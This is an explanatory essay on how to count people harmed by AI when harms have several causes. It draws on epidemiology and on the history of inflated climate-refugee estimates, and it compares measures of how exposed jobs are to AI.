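# Counting People Harmed by AI When Harms Have Several Causes

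## What a count of people harmed by AI must specify

A count of people harmed by AI is an estimate of how many people lost work, missed out on work, earned less, were injured or died because of artificial intelligence. Most counts concern jobs, and most concern generative AI, software that writes text and code on request and came into general use after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

AI is seldom the only cause of a harm. An employer that cuts staff after bringing in a chatbot to answer customers may also be losing customers, paying more to borrow, or shedding people it hired during the pandemic. To separate these causes, a count of people harmed by AI must specify four things: who counts as harmed, what it means for AI to have caused the harm, what would have happened to the same people without AI or with less of it (the counterfactual), and what period the count covers. Two counts of the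 same events, both made in good faith, can differ threefold because they specify one of these differently.

### Who counts as harmed

Official US figures on job loss show how much a count depends on who qualifies. Every two years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys households about displaced workers, whom it defines as people aged 20 or over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. Its *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports 3.3 million displaced workers for 2023 to 2025 when it counts only those who had held the job for at least three years, and 7.4 million when it counts everyone. The three-year rule mostly leaves out young workers, since few 23-year-olds have spent three years with one employer. AI is not among the listed reasons. Someone whose work a program took over would presumably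 answer that the employer had abolished the position. Of the displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years, 44.4 percent gave that answer, but it does not show why the employer abolished the position.

A count of lost jobs does not measure lower pay. Among long-serving workers who had lost a full-time job and were back in one by January 2026, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the survey two years earlier. People can also lose pay without first losing a job. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among the new graduates most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who trained as a programmer but now works in a shop would not appear in a count of lost jobs. Injuries and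 deaths come to light through reports of single cases, and adding them to redundancies would make the total hard to interpret, because a death and a lost job would each count as one.

Job losses can be counted gross, as every job that ended, or net, after subtracting the jobs created over the same period. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), private-sector workplaces that shrank or closed in the first quarter of 2026 lost 7.293 million jobs, while those that grew or opened gained 7.381 million, for a net gain of 88,000. Even the gross figure is partly net, because the Bureau compares each workplace's headcount in the last month of one quarter with its headcount in the last month of the next. An office that dismisses ten clerks and hires ten engineers in between shows no loss. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) makes the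 general point that net employment cannot reveal gross displacement, since departures, hours, wages and the division of tasks may all change while headcount stays the same.

Stocks and flows cause a similar confusion. A stock is how many people are in a condition on one date, and a flow is how many enter it over a period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports a stock of 7.3 million job openings on the last business day of July 2026 and a flow of 5.1 million hires during that month. The 7.4 million displaced workers are a flow over three years. By January 2026, 67.6 percent of them had work again and 19.3 percent were unemployed, so the stock of people displaced since 2023 and still looking for work was about 1.4 million. A headline about people "put out of work" could refer to either the 7.4 million or the 1.4 million.

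### Exposure, adoption and confounders

An exposed job is one with many tasks that AI could do, or that people already use it for. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) scored 9.4 million US job advertisements by having a language model identify the tasks in each and judge whether generative AI could substantially cut the time they take. Finance and insurance, professional services and information scored highest. Exposure alone doesn't show whether a job will disappear. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Employers can also keep an exposed job and rewrite it, and Wang and colleagues found them doing so on a large scale.

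Adoption means that an employer or worker uses AI. In a 2025 McKinsey survey that Wang and colleagues cite, 23 percent of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) in at least one part, and another 39 percent said it was experimenting with them. A bookkeeper's job is exposed to AI even if the firm uses none. If that job disappears, the firm's own use of AI cannot be the reason, though a rival firm's use might be.

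A confounder is something else that affects the harm and is also linked to AI exposure or adoption. Interest rates are the standard example. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) compares employment across five US industries in the first three quarters of 2025 and finds that information-processing industries shrank while healthcare grew. It acknowledges that interest rates affect financial services and that healthcare hiring was returning to normal after the pandemic. Banking is highly exposed to AI and sensitive to interest rates, so either could explain a fall in bank jobs. The paper argues that interest rates affect all regions alike, whereas the steepest declines came in the region with the most AI employers. But higher rates do more damage in regions with more banks and software firms, which weakens this argument. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to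 Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tried to test whether interest rates explain the falling share of young people in exposed jobs, but their measure of sensitivity to rates was too weak to rule this out.

### One hundred posts

Suppose a firm introduces AI in the same month that demand for its product falls, and it cuts 100 jobs. Suppose also that an auditor has complete evidence and knows, for each job, whether AI alone would have eliminated it and whether the fall in demand alone would have.

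| Posts | What was enough to end them | Without AI | Did AI play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Falling demand alone | Gone anyway | No |
| 20 | AI alone | Kept | Yes |
| 30 | Only the two together | Kept | Yes |
| 10 | Either one alone | Gone anyway | Yes |

How many of the 100 lost posts were due to AI depends on what "due to AI" means. If it means that AI was the only sufficient cause, the answer is 20. If it means that the firm would have kept the posts without AI, the answer is 50, which is the 20 plus the 30 that were lost only because both causes were present. This is the but-for count. Adding the 10 posts that either cause alone would have ended gives 60, the number of losses to which AI contributed. Tallies of employers' stated reasons use the single reason the firm announces, so they would count either all 100 or none.

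Epidemiologists have a model for such cases. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) describes a disease as beginning when a person has acquired every component of a sufficient cause, which is a set of factors that together produce the disease. A person may acquire more than one such set. The 30 posts fit a single set with two components, AI and weak demand, neither of which does harm alone. The 10 posts fit two complete sets at once. Gatto and Campbell call such causes redundant, a term they take from the philosopher David Lewis. Two events are redundant causes of a third if either would have caused it without the other, and it would not have happened with neither.

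Redundancy can make a but-for count misleading. Suppose all 100 posts were of the last kind, so that either AI or the fall in demand would have been enough to eliminate them. Removing only one cause would save none of the posts, so each cause has a but-for count of zero, even though 100 people are out of work. Gatto and Campbell warn that redundancy can make a true cause of a disease appear not to be a cause.

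Some courts have made a different mistake, confusing a but-for cause with a sole cause. In *Bostock* (2020), which held that federal law protects LGBT workers from discrimination, the US Supreme Court said that events often have "multiple but-for causes" and that a worker's protected trait need not be the main reason for a dismissal. According to Bloomberg Law's *Legal Test for Other Job Bias Claims Clarified in LGBT Decision* (2020), scholars said that some courts had wrongly demanded proof that bias was the only cause. A judge who made the same mistake with the invented firm would count 20 posts lost to AI instead of the 50 that meet the but-for test.

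Two people can agree on every line of the table and still report 20 and 60, because they disagree about what "due to" means. AI did end posts at this firm on any of the causal readings, but how many it ended can't be settled until someone picks a definition. The but-for count best suits practical questions, because it gives the number of posts that would have survived had AI stayed out of the firm. The contributing count suits someone who wants to know how widely AI figures in job losses. Neither count divides the 100 posts between the causes. The but-for counts are 50 for AI and 70 for falling demand, which add up to 120, so a division needs a further rule.

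Real firms have no such auditor. A manager who cuts jobs in a bad quarter may not know which of them would have survived a better one. Better evidence reduces that uncertainty, but the gap between 20, 50 and 60 existed even with perfect evidence.

### Which world without AI

The but-for count compares what happened with a world that lacks the cause, and there is more than one such world. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, raised this problem after a public dispute over how many deaths obesity causes. Such an estimate is supposed to give the number of deaths that would be avoided if obesity were eliminated. Levine asked which available intervention would bring about this reduction and what else it would change. Better data and statistical models cannot settle this, so the person making the estimate has to name the intervention.

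A count must also specify what "without AI" means. It could mean that this one firm never bought the software, that no firm did, or that firms adopted it more slowly. Suppose 15 of the 40 posts lost to weak demand went because customers had left for a rival that AI had made cheaper. If only the invented firm goes without AI, it still loses those 15 posts and the but-for count stays at 50. If no firm has AI, the invented firm keeps those customers and the 15 posts, so the count is 65. The count could also be below 50, because a firm that went without AI while its rivals used it might have lost even more customers, and some of the 50 posts with them.

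### Over what period

Suppose AI arrives in March and demand falls only in September. By the end of June the firm has cut 30 posts, the 20 that only AI was enough to end and the 10 that either cause was enough to end. Without AI it would have cut none by then, so the but-for count for the half-year is 30 out of 30. By December all 100 posts have gone. Falling demand would have ended the 10 in September anyway, so the but-for count for the whole year excludes them and is 50. The people in those 10 posts lost six months' wages to AI, but a year-end count of posts does not record that loss. If demand falls before AI arrives, those 10 posts have already gone, and AI contributes to 50 losses instead of 60.

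Gatto and Campbell work through a similar medical example. They imagine following 100 people with a certain gene deletion and 100 others identical in everything else for 12 years. Five people in the first group and three in the second develop liver cancer, so the deletion seems to multiply the risk by 1.7. Two of the five developed it from other causes, and the deletion contributed to the other three cases. Without the deletion, two of those three people would have stayed free of the disease for all 12 years, while the third would have developed it later in that period from hepatitis C and alcohol. Epidemiologists call all three etiologic cases but only the first two excess cases, which is a but-for count. Counting all three, the deletion multiplies the risk by 2.5. The comparison at year 12 gives only 1.7, even though the groups match perfectly, because it leaves out the third person. If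 the study had stopped before that person's other cause was complete, they would have been an excess case too.

In practice, nobody can observe which harms would have happened later anyway. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen where some staff develop asthma. Without strong biological assumptions, researchers cannot tell whether some of those people would have developed asthma later in the study without the allergen, so the usual methods tend to understate the allergen's contribution by an unknown amount. The same problem arises when AI ends a job a year before a recession would have ended it.

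Deaths are the extreme case, because everybody dies. Over a long enough period, everyone who died would have died anyway, whatever the cause. Counting years of life lost, a measure that *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* lists alongside the excess and etiologic shares, avoids this problem. Counting months of work lost would do the same for jobs.

### The people a firm never hires

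A dismissal ends a payroll entry, usually produces a letter, and often leads to a claim for unemployment benefit, whereas a decision not to hire may leave no record. This matters because US employers have been dismissing few people. Irwin reported that the monthly rate of layoffs and discharges in October 2026 was 1 percent, near its historic low, while the hiring rate was 3.4 percent. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) described a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs and suggested that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring, with no rise in unemployment.

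Meng and Chen distinguish several ways an employer might reach the same smaller staff. A hiring freeze cuts the number of young recruits without necessarily increasing departures. Leaving posts empty when people quit shrinks a cohort gradually. Layoffs take jobs from people who already had them. The public US data they used include counts of hires and departures but do not show whether the workplace had adopted AI, why a job ended, or whether a new recruit was entering work for the first time.

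Suppose the invented firm had also planned to hire 15 graduates but, with AI in place, hires none. AI has removed 15 openings, but nobody can name 15 people it harmed. If 600 graduates would have applied, the firm would have rejected 585 anyway, and even the firm does not know which 15 it would have chosen. Some of the 15 will have found equally good work elsewhere and come to no harm. Others will have taken jobs that would have gone to other people, who may never have heard of the firm. Meng and Chen argue that testing for a hiring freeze would require records of vacancies and accepted starts, linked to the employer's use of AI before the decision. Even those records would count posts without identifying the people harmed.

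## How climate refugee numbers were made and why researchers rejected them

Migration researchers have argued for some forty years over how many people environmental change has driven, or will drive, from their homes. Counting them raises the same difficulties as counting people harmed by AI. A family may leave a drying farm because the crop failed, because wages are higher in the city, because soldiers came through, or for all these reasons at once. The totals that reached the public made little allowance for this. They were 25 million for 1995 and 200 million for 2050, and most of them trace back to the British environmentalist Norman Myers.

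The usual term for these people, "climate refugees", has no legal standing. The 1951 United Nations convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who fears persecution there. Brown (2007), in *Climate change and forced migration*, points out that most people displaced by climate change will probably stay in their own countries, where the convention does not cover them and hardly anyone records who moves.

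### Twenty-five million in 1995

Essam El-Hinnawi brought the term "environmental refugees" into official use with a 1985 report for the United Nations Environment Programme, and a figure of 30 million goes back to that report. He defined them broadly, as people forced out of their traditional habitat, temporarily or permanently, by a marked environmental disruption, natural or man-made. Three years later Jodi Jacobson of the Worldwatch Institute, a research group in Washington, put the number at 10 million, and many authors repeated her figure without checking it. Myers still gave "at least 10 million" in *Environmental refugees in a globally warmed world* (1993), but by 1995 he and his co-author Jennifer Kent estimated 25 million. The figures differ because the writers counted different people or guessed differently, not because 20 million people went home between 1985 and 1988 and another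 15 million left between 1993 and 1995.

In *Environmental Refugees* (2005), a paper for a forum of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), Myers went through the parts of the 25 million again. For each part, he counted some of a larger group or yearly flow.

| Where | What Myers started from | Environmental refugees, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Sahel | 10 million people who had fled recent droughts | 5 million |
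| Horn of Africa, with Sudan | 11 million refugees of all types | 4 million |
| Rest of sub-Saharan Africa | 80 million people close to starvation | 7 million |
| China | 120 million internal migrants | 6 million |
| Mexico | 1 million new environmental refugees a year | 2 million |
| Dams and other public works | 10 million people moved each year | 1 million |

The parts add up to exactly 25 million, but some are much better supported than others. For the Sahel, Myers could use an observed outcome, since half of the people who fled the droughts had gone back and half had not. For the Horn of Africa, where there were many wars, he attributed four million of the eleven million refugees to the environment and gave no rule for the division. He counted six million people in China by taking 5 percent of the country's internal migrants. If he had taken 10 percent, the world total would have been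 31 million. He said these people left because farm plots had grown scarce after decades of population growth. The last million were displaced by construction rather than environmental decline.

Myers's definition made such choices hard to check. He defined environmental refugees as people who could no longer make a secure living because of drought, soil erosion and similar problems, together with population pressure and deep poverty. He granted that environmental and economic causes are sometimes difficult to tell apart and thought the distinction mattered little to the migrants, but it greatly affects the total. Myers was in effect counting people whose departure the environment had contributed to, and a reader could easily mistake the result for the number who would have stayed home if the environmental problems had not occurred.

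Myers also called his estimate of 25 million conservative, because 135 million people lived under threat of severe desertification and 550 million had chronic water shortages, and many of them might have moved without being counted. But the number of people living with a problem is weak evidence of how many have left because of it. Myers made the same inference in his forecasts.

### Two hundred million by 2050

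In 1993 Myers predicted 150 million environmental refugees by 2050. *Climate Migration Is about People, Not Numbers* (Durand-Delacre, Bettini and colleagues, 2021) lists the places he counted as Bangladesh, Egypt, China, India, other deltas and coasts, island states, and areas where farming would fail. Within two years he had raised the figure to 200 million. In a 2002 paper in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, he put the number of people at risk from rising seas at 26 million in Bangladesh, 12 million in Egypt, 73 million in China, 20 million in India and 31 million elsewhere, a total of 162 million. He added at least 50 million people at severe risk from drought and other climate disruption, and presented the sum of 212 million as some 200 million refugees.

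This sum does not include the share of people at risk who would leave. If a quarter of them moved, there would be 53 million migrants, and if half did, 106 million. In 2005 Myers wrote that climate change could leave 200 million people "overtaken by" failing rains, droughts and floods. That figure counts people living in affected places, and to call them all refugees he had to assume that everybody would leave.

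Brown collects evidence that people do not behave this way. The people most exposed to a drought are often the least able to leave. In the West African Sahel, households send young people away to earn wages after the harvest. After a good harvest, a family may be able to pay for a journey to Europe. After a bad one, it cannot afford the risk and the young people look for work in nearby cities, so a worse drought can reduce long-distance migration. During the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s, up to 300,000 people left the Great Plains. Those who went to California were mostly tenant farmers' families with above-average schooling and relatives already there, while landowners were more likely to stay.

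*Human tide* (2007), by the charity Christian Aid, gave a still higher figure, predicting that 1 billion people would be forced from their homes by 2050. The total consists of 50 million people fleeing conflict, 50 million fleeing natural disasters, 645 million making way for dams, mines and other development projects, 250 million displaced permanently by climate change, and 5 million refugees abroad. The 645 million is 15 million a year multiplied by 43 years. The charity assumed that conflict and disasters would each displace about 1 million people a year, which would give 43 million each over the same period, but it used 50 million for each.

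Adding the climate item to the disaster item gives the 300 million also associated with *Human tide*. That sum may count some people twice, because both items include floods and hurricanes. The 250 million climate figure came from an interview on 14 March 2007, in which Myers said he now thought his earlier figure was too low. Christian Aid also wrote in *Human tide* that climate change would push the number of displaced people to at least 1 billion, although development projects would displace nearly two-thirds of them. Durand-Delacre and colleagues found the 1 billion among the commonly cited figures for climate migration.

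### How one estimate became many

Official bodies repeated Myers's figures, which gave them more authority than his method justified. According to Brown, the 2001 *World Disasters Report* of the Red Cross and Red Crescent presented the 25 million as a current figure when it was six years old. Myers had said the number could double between 1995 and 2010, and in October 2005 the United Nations University told governments to prepare for 50 million environmental refugees by 2010. The 200 million figure appeared in publications from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and in the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. It was larger than the total number of people then living outside their country of birth, which was 192 million.

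Durand-Delacre and colleagues checked the references for three similar estimates of climate refugee numbers published by 2010, and traced all three to Myers. The Stern Review's 150 to 200 million came from his 1995 report, the 250 million in Christian Aid's *Human tide* came from the interview, and the 200 to 250 million in an article by the political scientists Frank Biermann and Ingrid Boas came from both. Because the estimates were not independent, their similarity was not good evidence that they were accurate. CARE Danmark, a Danish aid organisation, was still citing the interview in 2016.

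The range also reached European politics. According to *Environmentally driven migration in EU discourse* (2024), the European Union took up the subject in 1999, and analyses in the following decade commonly predicted 200 to 250 million environmental migrants. In 2008 the United Nations' deputy high commissioner for refugees spoke of a global-scale emergency.

Myers was more candid about the weakness of his estimate than many who quoted him. He told Brown that it had required "heroic extrapolations", though from the best data available. Robert McLeman, a Canadian geographer, told the magazine Geographical that Myers had made many of the projections on the back of an envelope, though he added that this was perhaps a slight exaggeration. Brown said he meant no criticism, since nobody knew how climate change would affect where people live. That is a fair defence of a first attempt in 1993, but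 a poor reason for governments to be planning around the same number fifteen years later.

### Gemenne's objections

Researchers such as Richard Black, Astri Suhrke and Stephen Castles had criticized these methods since the 1990s. The fullest review is *Why the numbers don't add up* (2011) by François Gemenne, a migration researcher at the University of Liège. He examined estimates of people already displaced and predictions of future displacement, and found no agreed figure and no agreed method for producing one. His objections apply to most of the numbers above.

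He began with the lack of a shared definition. Estimates of the number of people displaced by dams and roads show how much this matters. Myers counted about 1 million for 1995, including only those still living like refugees. Christian Aid counted 105 million for 2007, including everyone whom such projects had displaced at the time. Growth over twelve years may explain some of the gap, but a hundredfold difference has to come mainly from different definitions of "displaced".

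The estimates also gave each person's move a single cause. Myers listed poverty, landlessness, unemployment, epidemics, bad government and ethnic strife among the forces that push people out, but still counted those people as "environmental". Hurricane Katrina, which displaced over a million people on the American Gulf coast in 2005, shows how little a single label explains. Brown attributes the damage to the hurricane, but also to poor planning, neglected levees and the destruction of wetlands that might have weakened the storm.

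Gemenne's third complaint, that forecasters counted people at risk as if they were migrants, still applied after his article was published. Durand-Delacre and colleagues describe a case from 2017. One group of researchers had estimated that 1.4 billion people would be living near the coast and exposed to rising seas in 2060. Charles Geisler and Ben Currens used that number in a paper about climate migrants, and the Environmental Justice Foundation, a campaign group, cited their paper for a claim about climate refugees in the "millions or even billions".

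Counting everyone at risk also ignores what people do to avoid moving. Households usually try other things first, such as selling livestock, and governments can build sea walls. In 1991 a cyclone killed at least 138,000 people in Bangladesh and left as many as 10 million homeless, while a stronger hurricane that hit Florida and Louisiana the next year killed 65. Christian Aid itself reported an IPCC finding that between 1 million and 26 million people a year could be at risk from coastal flooding in the 2050s, depending on income, population and technology. Anyone who gives a single total for 2050 has to assume one of these futures, and Myers never said which one he assumed.

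Christian Aid estimated that about 163 million people were displaced in 2007 and that 1 billion would lose their homes by 2050. Comparing these figures doesn't show a sixfold rise, because the first is a stock, the number of people displaced at one time, and the second is a flow, the number who would become displaced over 43 years. The charity's own assumptions amount to about 23 million newly displaced people a year. Many of them would return or settle elsewhere long before 2050, so the number displaced at any one time might hardly grow.

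Finally, hardly any of these authors published a method that others could repeat. An interview, for example, cannot be rerun with different assumptions. Other researchers had no way to correct Jacobson's 10 million, Myers's shares of the refugees in each region or his revision to 250 million, so they could only reject these figures or take them on trust.

### Why floods are easier to count than droughts

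Gemenne judged counts of the people displaced by particular disasters to be sounder than other figures. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre, which the Norwegian Refugee Council runs from Geneva, compiles these counts from reports of evacuations, people in shelters and destroyed homes. In its early reports, it estimated that disasters displaced about 17 million people in 2009 and 42 million in 2010, when there were huge floods in China and Pakistan. Displacement can fall as fast as it rose between those years, but Myers's method could only produce a rising line.

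Officials know when a flood happened and which districts were under water, and they can reasonably assume that the people in shelters would otherwise have been at home that week. When rainfall declines over twenty years, nobody can identify the day a farm became unworkable. People leave one at a time, for reasons that always include money, and most move within their own country, where Brown found no system for collecting the data. Yet Brown expected slow change to permanently displace far more people than storms do, so the people who can be counted may well be the smaller group. Similarly, it is easier to count people harmed by layoffs than by hiring freezes.

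Event counts measure displacement by disasters, but they don't estimate how many fewer people a storm would have displaced in a cooler climate. The Centre also includes earthquakes, which have nothing to do with warming, and many of the people it counts return home within weeks. *Migration and sustainable development* (2024) gives an average of more than 25 million people a year displaced internally by weather disasters over the previous decade. This is similar to Myers's 25 million for 1995, but his figure was the total number of people who had left more or less for good. The Centre's 2025 report shows how much the two measures can differ, with 45.8 million disaster displacements during 2024 and 9.8 million people still displaced by disasters at the end of that year.

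### Does policy need a total?

Gemenne ended his review with ways to improve the figures, and he argued that policy needs some idea of the scale. Biermann and Boas had a practical reason to agree. They proposed an international agreement to protect and resettle climate refugees, with its own fund, and designing the fund requires knowing whether it will serve two million people or two hundred million. Brown observed that decision makers are hard to persuade without concrete figures.

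The need is real, but it does not make any particular number better, and Biermann and Boas used Myers's range. Boas later wrote a chapter with Durand-Delacre and twelve others that is the sharpest attack on such figures. She had evidently come to see the numbers differently, whether or not she changed her mind about the fund.

Durand-Delacre and colleagues object more to how large numbers are used in public than to bad arithmetic. Campaigners use them to win support for cutting emissions and helping the victims. Newspapers report the top of the range without the conditions and write of waves and floods of migrants, which gives politicians evidence for stricter borders. Myers's 2005 paper supports part of this account. He wanted governments to recognise environmental refugees and pay for tree planting and development. To persuade a European audience, he cited North Africans crossing to Sicily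 and Spain, and warned that the existing stream would look like a trickle beside the floods to come. Christian Aid knew in 2007 that some experts distrusted such predictions because they might inflame debates about immigration.

It is harder to show that the numbers changed any policy. Durand-Delacre and colleagues claim that the figures strengthened anti-migrant politics, but they rely mostly on studies of how texts portray migrants. European governments also had many other reasons to tighten their borders, so the figures would be one cause among several.

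They also argue that looking for a single driver of migration is a mistake, because climate affects people only through prices, land rights, family ties and government. They would prefer interviews and fieldwork that follow people over time, alongside better data. Reviews of the statistical work support their argument, since it remains very difficult to justify naming any one factor as the main reason people move. The argument rules out sorting migrants into climate migrants and others, but it is still possible to ask how many fewer people would have moved had the climate changed less, even if every migrant had several reasons for moving.

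### Modelling the difference

The World Bank's 2018 report *Groundswell* addresses that second question. Kanta Kumari Rigaud and colleagues used a gravity model, in which places attract more people if they are larger, closer or have better prospects. They projected where people in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Latin America would live in 2050, first with population and economic change alone, and then with the effects of climate change on water, crops and sea level added. Their estimate of climate migration is the difference between the two projections.

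This answers several of Gemenne's complaints. The comparison is explicit, the method is public, and people living in a dry district count only if the model projects that they will leave it. The report estimates up to 143 million internal migrants by 2050 with high emissions and unequal development, and between 31 and 72 million with lower emissions. A second report in 2021 estimates up to 216 million, mainly because it covers six regions instead of three.

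The model also has drawbacks. It estimates net shifts between areas of the map, so people who move a short distance or are replaced by newcomers aren't counted. It leaves out sudden disasters and anyone who crosses a border. No one can check its result against a list of names, because the migrants exist only as a difference between two projections. Even a careful estimate can be misreported. Columbia University's *Climate Migrants Will Soon Shift Populations of Many Countries, Says World Bank* states in its text that as many as 143 million people might move if emissions stay high, but its title drops the condition and changes "might" to "will".

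More recent work has moved further from a single total. Benveniste, Huybers and Proctor (2025), in *Global climate migration is a story of who and not just how many*, found that the same weather can make some people more likely to cross a border and others less likely, depending on their age and education. *Migration and sustainable development* reports that political violence and repression remain the main drivers of refugee movements, and that climate has less influence. In the mid-2020s, the field had yearly counts of disaster displacement and conditional projections of movement within countries caused by slow climate change, but no accepted number of climate refugees.

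### Eight tests for a headline number

The climate dispute suggests eight questions to ask about any count of victims, including victims of AI. A count that fails one of them may still be useful if readers know which one.

1. Would two people working from the same records count the same cases? "Workers affected by AI" fails, because it could mean people who lost a job, took a pay cut or were given new software.
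2. Does the figure count people who came to harm, or people who might? The number of exposed jobs belongs with Myers's 162 million people at risk from the sea.
3. What part must AI have played? The maker of the figure should state whether it is a but-for count or includes every harm to which AI contributed, and how they dealt with confounders.
4. What is the counterfactual? The maker of the figure should name one, even if it is only the continuation of an earlier trend.
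5. Does the estimate allow for what people do in response? Workers change occupation and employers rewrite jobs. A forecast needs a measured share of people at risk who actually come to harm, or at least an openly assumed one.
6. Is the figure a stock or a flow, gross or net, and for what dates?
7. Could somebody else rebuild it from published data and a published method? Where several reports give similar figures, each has to be traced to its origin, and those that copy the same estimate count once.
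8. Has the headline kept the range and the conditions? The upper end of a worst-case scenario is not a forecast.

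## Jobs exposed to AI are not jobs lost

The largest numbers in the debate about AI and work are totals of exposed jobs: 47 percent of American jobs, 300 million jobs, two in five jobs worldwide. Researchers derived each total from scores or ratings they gave to occupations, but it reached the public as something close to a count of lost jobs.

### How researchers build a score

Most recent scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks each occupation into tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had human annotators and an early version of GPT-4 rate 19,265 of these tasks. They called a task directly exposed if a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, could by itself cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. They put tasks in a separate class if someone would first have to build more software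 around the model to save that much time, and rated the rest unexposed. The main score gives a directly exposed task a weight of 1 and a task that needs more software a weight of 0.5, then averages over the occupation, with core tasks counting double.

Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between AI helping a worker and AI replacing one, and they did not predict when either would happen. They also acknowledged that their annotators knew the models better than they knew most of the occupations.

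In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a score of jobs' exposure to AI based on use. Its researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory counted a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it feasible for AI and enough people were using Claude for it at work. Authorising drug refills, for instance, is fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, but they had not seen anyone use Claude for it. They gave full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which a person and Claude share the work, then weighted each task by the share of working time it takes up. In computer and mathematical occupations, the feasibility score is 94 percent and the usage score is 33 percent.

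### One occupation, four scores

Imagine a payroll clerk whose week consists of four tasks.

| Task | Share of the week | Could AI halve the time? | Use of AI seen at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering staff questions by email | 20% | Yes, on its own | Clerk and AI together |
| Writing the monthly summary | 10% | Yes, on its own | Automated |
| Checking timesheets in the firm's own system | 50% | Only with more software | None |
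| Settling disputes in person | 20% | No | None |

With the usual weights, the clerk's exposure is 20 + 10 + half of 50, or 55 percent. The score is 30 percent if software nobody has built yet gets no weight, and 80 percent if it gets full weight. The usage-based score is half of 20, plus 10, or 20 percent. Meng and Chen warn that the half weights in the two methods are not interchangeable, because one stands for missing software and the other for shared work.

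None of these four figures is the share of clerks who will lose their jobs. Suppose a firm employs ten such clerks and AI exactly halves the time of every exposed task. AI alone frees 15 percent of their hours, the work of one and a half clerks. Adding the missing software raises this to 40 percent, the work of four. The firm could dismiss four people, or keep all ten and have them check the timesheets more thoroughly. The choice depends on costs and on how much payroll work the firm wants done, and the score includes neither.

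Many published totals include everyone in an occupation with an AI exposure score above 50 percent. Such a total would include all ten clerks if tasks that depend on missing software get half weight, and none of them if those tasks get no weight.

### How much the choice of score matters

For the whole United States, the count of exposed workers varies by tens of millions depending on how much weight is given to tasks that AI could help with only if more software were built. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, used the 2023 ratings to count workers in occupations scoring above 50 percent. They found 5.5 million when these tasks got no weight, 36.2 million at the usual half weight, and 74.1 million at full weight. They argue that no evidence can settle the weight, because it is a judgement about how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. That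 seems right for a score of present ability, though someone forecasting the next five years could at least study how fast firms build such software.

The choice of method also changes which jobs rank high. Mouchel and colleagues had seven freely downloadable language models rate the tasks again using recent news, research abstracts and details of working conditions, then fitted the result to observed use of Claude. Court reporters fell from 96 percent to 21, and general pediatricians from 48 to 5. Market research analysts rose from 50 to 89, and paralegals from 53 to 86. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations above the threshold was 4.7 percent under the 2023 ratings and 0.5 percent under the new index. A retraining programme that followed the new index would therefore spend more of its money on better-paid people.

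Part of that shift comes from who uses Claude. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its uncorrected ranking puts statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries among the most exposed occupations. When the ranking is corrected for how a platform's users differ from the whole workforce, exposure moves towards large service and administrative occupations that need mid-level skills.

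The usage-based score also doesn't independently support the 2023 ratings, because it uses them as a filter. A task that Eloundou and colleagues rated unexposed scores zero however many people use Claude for it. Usage before filtering is better evidence. Anthropic found that 97 percent of the tasks it observed had been rated feasible. This suggests that the ratings are good at identifying where people will use AI, but it doesn't show that they can identify who will lose work.

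*AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited studies by the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 13 reported or predicted significant displacement, 13 concluded that the effect was unclear and two expected new jobs to offset the losses. More than half of the first 13 relied on an AI model to judge what AI could do. TechEquity's most useful objection is to the last step of the usual argument, from workers having exposed tasks to their being "at risk", because it assumes that an employer who can replace someone will do so. But TechEquity makes the headlines seem slightly better supported than they are. It describes the test of exposure as whether AI could do a task as well as an expert, while Eloundou and colleagues asked only whether AI could halve the time the task takes.

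### Forty-seven percent of US jobs

In the best-known estimate of exposure, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47 percent of US employment at high risk of computerisation. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a program on those labels to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They counted every worker in an occupation with a probability above 70 percent. Frey and Osborne thought automation on this scale might be possible within a decade or two, but wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate. Press accounts often turned the figure into a forecast that nearly half of American jobs would disappear within twenty years.

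By 2023, ten years later, US employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls. This growth counts against the press version, since losses on that scale, spread evenly, would have removed nearly a quarter of the jobs by then. It doesn't refute Frey and Osborne, who made no forecast of employment, and a growing total can hide heavy losses in particular occupations.

Rating whole occupations was part of the problem. People with the same job title often do different tasks, and some tasks are harder to automate than others. When Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn allowed for these differences in 2017, they estimated that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk.

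Similarly, a prominent study once judged roughly a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate, according to Anthropic research.

### Three hundred million jobs, then fifteen million

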